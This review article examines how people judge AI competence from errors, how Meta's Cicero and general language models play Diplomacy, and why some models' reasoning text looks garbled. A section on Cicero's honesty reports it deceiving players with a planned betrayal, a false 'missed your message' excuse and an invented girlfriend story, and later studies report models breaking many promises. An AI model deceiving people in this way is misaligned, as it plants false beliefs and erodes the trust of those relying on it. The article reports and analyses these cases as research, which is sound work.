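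In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for these reactions in training, since some mistakes damage trust more than others. Such training would make strange answers rarer without necessarily making the remaining answers more correct.

People can also blame an AI for failing at something it was never meant to do. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants pictures of people near railway tracks, with red marks on everyone a simulated AI had detected, and asked them to rate its performance. Participants considered how plausible its mistakes were, such as whether it had missed someone half hidden or in plain sight. But where people stood relative to the tracks influenced the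 ratings most, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and only had to find people. Participants apparently couldn't help judging the AI as they would a human lookout, who would deserve a worse rating for missing somebody lying on the rails than for missing somebody on the platform.

### When easy errors made little difference

A more recent experiment did not find the expected penalty for errors on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in advance and recruited 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching chart of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

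Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it drew the right one. The rules gave them a financial incentive to bid honestly, so a bid of 25 cents from someone indifferent to risk means they expected the tool to succeed half the time.

More errors led to lower bids, as expected. The average was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but given the margin of error, failing on simple diagrams rather than complex ones could have lowered bids by as much as 3 cents, about the same as two extra errors.

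The results of the diagram experiment and the parenting study may differ because the pattern of errors in the diagram experiment was easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI's strengths match what a user expects and how clearly the user can see those strengths. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people don't distrust it for being unable to hold a conversation, because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the tasks ran in order of difficulty or in reverse, and the errors were grouped at one end. Participants could see that the tool failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones. If they bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, the average bid would hardly change. Dewey's mistakes followed no pattern that a parent could see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that a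 model can be very good on average but still hard to use well when users cannot tell where it will fail.

The two studies also measured different things. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the task how much they expected AI to help them, and errors on simple diagrams harmed these expectations more than errors on complex ones. So beliefs may have changed without much effect on bids. This can't be the whole explanation, because the parents changed their behavior as well as their beliefs. But the articles were a free alternative, and a small loss of trust may be enough to change which of two free options people choose.

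Experience with AI might matter too. Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, and the pattern appeared only in the groups that saw five errors, so the evidence is weak. If the finding is right, the earlier experiments, which ran in 2023 and 2024, may overstate how strongly people react now that AI's uneven abilities are familiar.

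The mistakes themselves also differ. A simple diagram with a wrong arrow is a failure at an easy task, but still recognisably an attempt at it. The baby-food answer looks as if the system had not understood the question at all. Conversational incoherence is more like the baby-food answer, so the parenting study is probably the better guide to how people react to it.

### From one ability to another

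The customer's inference goes further than the parents'. The parents used a chatbot's answers to some parenting questions to judge how well it would answer others, while the customer concludes from a chat about refunds that a model cannot plan.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this step a name, the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model answer one question changes what a person expects of it on another. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′. The change in belief is

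Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is what the person believed beforehand.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks used to test language models, on subjects from mathematics and law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to change what people expected in arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence. A program the researchers trained on the responses estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change expectations in advanced chemistry, while a wrong answer was more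 likely to change them. Human projection would produce the same asymmetry.

People also inferred too much from success. Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what it is good at. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets only right answers. If the same person sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all three subjects and uses it equally for each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

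To test real models for this, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on the cases where it is wrong. A large α describes someone for whom mistakes are serious, such as a doctor who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. At the 99% level it had the worst, 0.379, because people were too confident in it after seeing it succeed. The gap at that level was small (the best model scored 0.392), the beliefs came from the trained program instead of directly from people, and the models are old. Still, the finding illustrates how people both overestimate and underestimate an uneven system.

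*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the customer's leap from chat to planning is not unusual, even though most single answers have little effect. In January 2023, 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, in 16 sets of 12. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The AI was a set of older language models that the researchers had chosen to match the human scores on each topic, so the AI and the people had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

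Participants without feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by less than 1. To see how people thought the partner's abilities fitted together, Kelly and colleagues fitted two models of the same general kind as Dreyfuss and Raux's, in which the expected score depends on

perceived ability − perceived difficulty

In one version of the model, the partner had a single ability, and in the other it had a separate ability for each topic. The second version fitted better, so people noticed that the AI was stronger in some topics than in others. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, even after seeing its scores. When the AI was weak, participants lowered their expectations on all four topics after the first round, including maths and video games, where they had already underrated it.

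People may have generalized more in Kelly and colleagues' study than in Vafa and colleagues' because they saw whole scores over many rounds rather than one answer at a time. One odd remark about a television comedy may not change what people think of an AI's arithmetic, but a conversation that goes wrong repeatedly is more like a bad score and may affect their judgment of its other abilities.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) comes closest of these studies to examining judgments of planning. Its 240 participants worked with one AI assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, ten times each and in varying order. Each time, they decided whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The researchers had scripted the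 AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on pictures.

People carried part of their opinion of the AI from one kind of work to the next. Someone who ended a task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next one expecting it to do 3 to 4 points better. If the same holds from grammar to travel plans, a person whose opinion of the AI drops by 30 points over its grammar will expect its travel plans to be right about 10 points less often.

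Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The same system does all three jobs, and if its abilities are correlated at all, a poor result in one job is some evidence about the others. Whether a carry-over of a third is too much depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated.

The study also differs from the customer's case. The travel task asked for a one-day itinerary with a single right answer, not a long plan or a contest with an opponent, and checking grammar is different from holding a conversation. None of these experiments had people talk with an incoherent AI and then judge its strategic competence, as players of the board game Diplomacy could with an AI called Cicero, and none asked what people thought the AI intended. The claim that a bad chat makes people underrate an AI's planning is therefore a reasonable extrapolation,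 not a measured result.

People can also judge one system by the performance of another. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier work by Richardson and others on a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Similarly, someone who gave up on ChatGPT's old voice mode might have dismissed a coding agent they had never tried.

### First impressions and later errors

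How long a bad impression lasts depends partly on how quickly people revise it. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal observer who changes a belief after each answer by

(result − current belief) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of earlier observations that the person's starting belief is worth, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Suppose someone begins with a belief of 80%, as firm as if it rested on nine observations. One wrong answer should lower it by 8 points, to 72%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which here would be 4 points.

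This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and to judge it more harshly than a human adviser. Anthis and colleagues note that other researchers have found the opposite, with people preferring algorithms to human judgment. High expectations may explain some of the harsh reactions. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of the estimates gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of being right, and a single mistake is a shock to someone who expects perfection. A small change in belief can also change a decision if the person was close to choosing something else.

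In the trivia experiment, people's estimates of their partner's scores changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, and never quite reached the real scores. Kelly and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people whose first impression of an AI was good later predicted its performance more accurately than people whose first impression was bad.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) provides some evidence from robots about repeated errors. In the study, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that was made to fail three times. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip a piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw three different ones. Varied failures lowered the robot's perceived intelligence more than repeated ones did, especially at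 the second failure. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, even without identifying the problem, than when it continued without acknowledging it.

By that standard the help-desk model did almost everything wrong. Its mistakes were all different, and even its apology showed that it had not detected them. People plausibly see a string of different errors as general incompetence, but one recurring error as a single fault they can work around. The sample was small, though, and a robot's failed grip is quite unlike a muddled chat.

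Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe earlier research in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure, and fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again. In other studies, trust grew even though the errors continued. Professional dancers learned to anticipate an unpredictable robot. Logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned what to expect from its suggestions and where to adjust them. These professionals judged the system by its plans, which the help-desk customer never saw.

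## Strong strategy with weak messages in the game Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy lets people both talk with an AI and see how well it plans. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 provinces called supply centres, each of which lets its owner keep one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 wins. Every turn, the players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. The powers start fairly evenly matched, so players need allies to get ahead, but they don't have to keep their promises.

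*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's Cicero, the first AI to play the full game at a human level. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), described an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people". Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous opponents and sent about 130 messages a game. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

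### How Cicero works

Cicero has two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The planner predicts what the other players are likely to do and picks moves that should work well against them. It learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. According to The Decoder, Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when the turn ends.

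The language model receives Cicero's planned moves, such as sending a fleet to Portugal when playing France, and writes messages to fit them. A filter then discards messages that would put Cicero at a disadvantage, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026).

The help-desk customer would recognise some of Cicero's faults. According to The Decoder, it sometimes justified a proposal illogically or contradicted its own plans.

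### Games with meaningless messages

Newspapers credited Cicero's success to its skill at negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested this by having Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three sent ordinary English messages in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched only to the year and to the powers of the sender and receiver. These messages were fluent but seldom related to the position on the board, so they were a fairly pure form of conversational incoherence.

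The games stopped after 14 turns of movement. Wongkamjan and colleagues then fitted a linear model to the results:

final supply centres = baseline + effect of the power played + effect of the kind of message

The baseline was a copy that played Russia, the median power, and sent random messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of message, restricted to game actions, added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). Messages in ordinary English did no better, and neither kind differed significantly from random messages.

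The interval allows for a modest benefit. Seven players sharing 34 centres average just under five each, so an extra 0.9 would be nearly a fifth of that. But a large benefit is very unlikely, and an observer who judged these copies by whether their messages made sense would have learned almost nothing about how they would finish.

However, no human read the random messages. Nonsense might hurt Cicero if people refused to ally with it, or help if they dismissed it as harmless and left a border undefended. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a few more games against people in which Cicero's messages would contain only moves, but those games would not show how people respond to nonsense.

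Cicero's design also limits how far the result applies to other systems. The researchers could replace its messages without damaging its planner because the planner was a separate module. The help-desk model has no such division, so whatever makes it lose track of a conversation could also make it lose track of a plan. Cicero shows that a system can combine excellent strategy with meaningless messages, but not that this is common when the same network produces both.

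### Games against people

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining seats. The people came from Diplomacy forums and knew that they would face a bot. Cicero won 20 of the games, partly because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had had an equal chance, it would have won about 14. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the average number of supply centres that people and Cicero had at the end when playing the same power.

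| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better with every power, although the lead was tiny for Italy and some of the human averages rest on very few games.

Cicero's messages were less effective than its moves. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their intended moves before each round of negotiation, and logged Cicero's intended moves. A program then picked out the moves that players suggested to each other. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the receiver made the suggested move and had not already planned it. For example, if Germany planned to move to the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, England had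 persuaded Germany.

People and Cicero each made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People followed 21.1% of the suggestions they got from other people, but only 10.9% of those from Cicero. Cicero followed 8.6% of the suggestions it got from people.

Cicero's messages may not deserve all the blame for this, because players who thought they were talking to a bot may have ignored good suggestions. People who had played against Cicero before identified it more accurately than newcomers did, which suggests that it had a recognisable manner. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how well players spotted bots with an F-score, which combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were correct. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, but this is weaker evidence because most opponents were bots, so a player who accused everybody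 would also have scored about 0.8.

The time limit may have mattered too. Players had ten minutes per turn, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat as people did. The researchers suspect the volume overwhelmed some inexperienced players early on. Longer turns would give people more time to build alliances, and Cicero's weakness at persuasion might then hurt its results more.

Even among people, the use of negotiation tactics correlates only modestly with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as apologising, building rapport and discussing moves, in a large set of online games between people. The correlation between using a tactic and the supply centres a player gained that year ranged from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves.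 The paper also found that language models negotiate differently from people, so an observer who judges a model's negotiation by human standards may misjudge it.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) also separated Cicero's moves from its messages, by offering them to human players as advice. In 12 games with 41 players, novices accepted 33% of the suggested moves but only 6% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages. Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results and advice on moves alone with slightly better ones, but players who received both did best. Cicero's messages may therefore have been useful mainly alongside the moves they were written for. With only 12 games, these differences are suggestive at most.

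### Suspicion and underestimation

Cicero's opponents were suspicious of it. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 38% disagreed that the AI players had communicated transparently, while 21% disagreed that the human players had. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, so they may read a message that doesn't fit the board as a trick, whereas the help-desk customer would see a malfunction and might think the AI was harmless.

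Their suspicions were not very accurate. People labelled 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients caught only five. The researchers also built a detector for broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

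The detector's errors make that comparison unreliable. When experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages, the detector had a precision of 0.51, so only about half of the messages it flagged were real broken commitments. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The 19 false alarms came to 0.4% of the sample, more than half the rate at which the detector flagged Cicero's messages to people. The detector also looked only for specific moves, so it did not flag a human playing Italy who falsely promised Turkey an alliance. The figures don't suggest that Cicero broke more promises than people did, but they don't establish that it was more honest.

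Nobody asked the players whether Cicero's messages made them underestimate its strategy. The closest evidence comes from Diplodocus, another Meta program, which plays a version of the game without messages. Zijlstra recalls that when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets, although Germany is traditionally a land power and fleets did little to defend it. Most humans playing France had a chance to attack but left Germany alone because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. The strategy was extremely effective. People misjudged a strong player because of its strange moves, not its messages, but their mistake is similar to the customer's.

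### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta tried to make Cicero honest, and described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined its game records and concluded that it had become "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or goals of its own.

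Park and colleagues' main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to trick England and move into the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

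Zijlstra's description is less sinister, but it still includes some deception. He says Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, so it seldom lied about what it was going to do. When it planned to attack someone, the possible messages were honest about the attack, the filter rejected all of them, and Cicero went silent. If that player's cooperation was still useful on the next turn, Cicero often began by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. Players often forgave the attack as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, unless it had used the same excuse on them before.

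This may be the clearest example from Diplomacy of an apparent conversational lapse misleading people about strategy. Cicero seemed to have missed a message, but its planner had chosen the move and its filter had blocked any warning. Players who believed the excuse went on helping an opponent now in a stronger position. The excuse needn't have been part of any plan, since a language model could produce it just because people often write it after a silence.

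*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, even though its developers aimed for honesty. By that standard, Park and colleagues are right to call Cicero deceptive. Their stronger claim of premeditation is less certain. Cicero recalculated its plan with every message, so it might have dropped the plan against England and later returned to it. The moves it planned at the time of each message would be better evidence on this than the messages. The story about the girlfriend was plainly false, but it had nothing to do with any planned move. Whether any of this implies intent depends on what "intent" means for such a system.

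The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often it broke specific commitments, but their detector could miss false alliances and would not count a strategic silence or a false excuse. Cicero may well have broken few explicit promises and still misled people regularly.

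### Language models that plan and talk

More recent studies use general-purpose language models that write both the messages and the orders. These models' messages and play still differ in quality, but unlike with Cicero, the messages are sometimes better than the play.

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) compared models' results with and without negotiation. In games with four AI players, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0 to 5. Yet o1 was the most persuasive of the six models tested. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's. Someone who read only the messages would probably have overestimated how well o1 was doing.

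When o1 could negotiate, the success rate of its orders rose from 70% to 85% for moves and from 44% to 83% for attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' suggestion that negotiating disrupted its reasoning. Its messages also favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, so it may have negotiated away its own chances to expand.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, suspect something similar about a later OpenAI model, o3. They had various models play France 20 times each against six copies of a small model, and scored them on how long they survived, how many centres they held and how early they won. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Other players were friendlier to o3, and Duffy and colleagues think it may have been reluctant to take territory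 from its allies. But scores varied a lot from game to game, so the apparent effect of messages could also be partly chance.

Models that chatted well also tended to play well. Duffy and colleagues compared 12 models' Diplomacy scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website that computes ratings from people's votes between two models' answers. The correlation was substantial, at 0.65, but the ratings accounted for about 42% of the variation in the scores, so large exceptions were possible. Qwen3-235B, for example, had a much higher rating than Llama 3.3 70B (1,397 against 1,316) but a lower score (35.4 against 38.1).

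Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether four of the models kept their promises. The models broke between 35% and 51% of them. Kimi-K2 broke the most but still had the second-highest score of the 12 models, so an observer could not safely infer weak play from its broken promises.

Some of the broken promises probably were signs of weakness, though. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, with models breaking the promises that would restrict them most, but they also report that models often wrote invalid support orders. A model that promises support and then writes an order that the game rejects has failed to carry out its own plan rather than betrayed its ally, and the ally would be right to think less of its competence.

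The prompt also affected how well the models played. Devstral-Small, which also played the six opponents, won 3 of 10 games as France with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that strongly encouraged it to attack. Its poor initial results were partly due to the prompt rather than its strategic ability, and a model's poor conversation can likewise be partly due to something other than its ability.

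*Age of LLM* (2026) found a similarly weak link between messages and skill in a different game, a war between two language models that could exchange messages freely. Courtesy at the start of a match correlated only weakly with skill, and near the end, 28% of the messages from losing models contained threats the models could not carry out. Confident messages were therefore no better a guide to skill than incoherent ones would have been.

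### When messages matter

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B play Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points for holding more supply centres than they have armies and fleets. Players can therefore do well by disarming together, but this is risky unless they trust one another. The copies achieved clearly higher welfare when they could exchange meaningful messages than when they sent random ones or none.

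This result differs from Cicero's, but the two are compatible. Cicero's planner had trained extensively on the game and could predict other players' moves fairly well without help from messages. Gemma had no specialised planner, and its version of the game rewarded cooperation much more. In such a game, incoherent messages could be a strategic handicap.

Mohammed and colleagues then divided the players into two language groups and put a translation model between them. An automatic measure of translation quality poorly predicted how well the players coordinated. Unnecessary openings such as "Sure, here is the translation" appeared 2,142 times. They were strongly associated with lower quality scores (a correlation of −0.93) but had almost no relationship with failed orders (0.03). Translations also turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times. The quality measure barely reflected this mistake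 (0.08), but games with more of these mistakes had more conflicts between units (0.34).

These correlations don't prove that the mistranslations caused the conflicts, but a fluent message that reverses the intended meaning could plausibly do more damage than a clumsy one that preserves it. Checking whether an AI's messages match the board and the moves that follow is a better way to judge its play than checking whether they sound natural.

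## Garbled reasoning text and correct answers

Cicero wrote its messages for other players to read. Many newer models also write reasoning text before they answer, and this text may be useful mainly to the model itself. The engineer at the software company might open the record of the repair and find half-sentences, stray Chinese words and sudden changes of direction, followed by a clear summary and a working program. Whether the engineer should doubt the model's ability depends on what garbled the text.

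### Training that rewards only the answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token depends on the text so far. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later, even if a person can't follow the text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version of the training on checkable results that Karpathy wrote about, with almost no pressure on readability. DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded each attempt at a problem by

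reward = accuracy + format

The format part only required the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek compared each attempt's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 have the correct format. Each right attempt gets an A of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any garbled passages, and everything in the wrong attempts less likely, even if it is clearly written.

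The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek used it because people prefer text they can read.

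The original procedure does not favour nonsense, and a model that starts out writing ordinary English may well continue. But if its style drifts without hurting its answers, the procedure does not correct the drift.

### Illegible reasoning and a faulty host

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the reasoning text of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way.

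In the R1 experiment, the model answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, and a score of 7 or more meant the text was close to gibberish. One passage from a chemistry question began "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

Jose then tested whether the garbled text helped the model answer correctly. When he cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and had the model answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the garbled part helped, but cutting off clear reasoning halfway would also remove steps the model needs. He also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. Legibility did correlate with accuracy on many individual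 questions, but the correlation was positive on some and negative on others, so they largely cancelled out.

The R1 results were soon called into doubt in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist and who had used R1 a great deal and found its reasoning long but fluent. R1's parameters are public, so many companies can host the model. Nostalgebraist suspected that Jose's host, Targon, had set it up badly, and reran Jose's code through another host, Novita, to check.

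| R1's results | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Runs scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The same model became much easier to read and more accurate. Of the 60 most garbled runs in the original data, 42 ended in a wrong answer. Difficulty could explain some of that, since harder questions produce both more garbled text and more mistakes. But nostalgebraist also compared the two hosts on the questions where Targon's reasoning was most garbled. Targon's copy got 78% of them wrong, and Novita's got 48% wrong. These questions were harder than average for both copies, but difficulty can't explain a 30-point gap on the same questions.

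Both hosts apparently stored R1's weights at the same reduced precision, so the fault was probably somewhere else in Targon's set-up. DeepSeek no longer hosts R1, so neither host can be compared with an official version. It is also unclear why a faulty set-up would garble the reasoning but not the final answers, though it may be because the answers are much shorter.

Jose called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He had relied on the hosts' labels when he should have tested which hosts ran the model properly. Others had also told him that GPT-4o gave some reasoning too high an illegibility score when it was only hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge.

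He still thinks the tests with shortened and repeated reasoning show that models get some use out of illegible text, and that the results for QwQ probably depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He also points out that garbled reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the clear reasoning it might have written instead. nostalgebraist agrees that this is possible. The rerun shows that the garbled copy did worse than a readable one, but it doesn't show that the garbled copy would have done just as well if it had stopped when the nonsense began.

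So in the best-documented case of a model writing gibberish and then answering clearly, the gibberish was probably a true sign of a damaged system. In the original data, about 35% of the runs with wrong answers were highly illegible, compared with 10% of the rest, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 3.5. An observer who gave a run a 50% chance of being wrong should have raised that to nearly 80% after seeing that its reasoning was gibberish.

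That observer would have been right about Targon's copy but wrong to conclude that R1 itself could do no better. The hosting was an auxiliary factor that somebody could remove by changing hosts.

Compressing a model can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a small model derived from R1 on mathematics in eight languages. Storing each of its weights in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.4 points and its rate of reasoning in the right language by 5.4 points.

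### Text that is hard to read but useful

Text can also be hard to read because it leaves out steps. A mathematician's notes may be useless to a student and still contain a correct proof.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured the legibility of a model's reasoning by how often a weaker model could complete the task when given an unfinished piece of it. If the weaker model often succeeded, the reasoning had spelled out enough for a less capable reader to continue. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions from the American law school admission test.

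More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, meaning reasoning that a weaker reader found harder to follow, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 at 81% but ranked 11th for usefulness. QwQ ranked highly for usefulness but was only 51% accurate. An observer who judged the models' competence by the usefulness of their reasoning would therefore have underrated GPT-OSS-120B.

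Strong models don't have to be hard to follow. Kimi-K2 ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Length seems to matter more than ability, since longer reasoning tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.68). Roytburg and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's low rank to condensed reasoning, which saves computation but leaves gaps that a weaker model can't fill.

R1 ranked third for usefulness, which fits nostalgebraist's view that its reasoning is readable when a host runs it properly. That ranking would be surprising if R1's reasoning were normally full of random words.

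Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a stronger model's solution was right. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, the judges' F-score was 0.85 for R1's reasoning and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. Condensed reasoning can therefore hide mistakes as well as competence. On the science questions, usefulness did not help predict how well the judges did once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the judges lacked the necessary knowledge. The study had no human readers, and people may find different things hard to follow.

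Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people about reasoning text and also used it to train models. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using one of four kinds of reasoning text as examples: R1's own reasoning from problems it had solved, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written afterwards by another model, and short correct reasoning generated by a simple program. Training on R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while training on the program's reasoning produced some of the lowest.

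The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people. Readers rated how well they could follow each step without confusion at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's reasoning and 4.84 for the program's. They rated the mental effort of reading at 4.65 for R1 and 2.31 for the program. R1's text was tiring to read, but 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, which suggests that readers didn't find it to be gibberish. The small models could still learn from the text that people liked least, perhaps because it was longer and showed more of the work.

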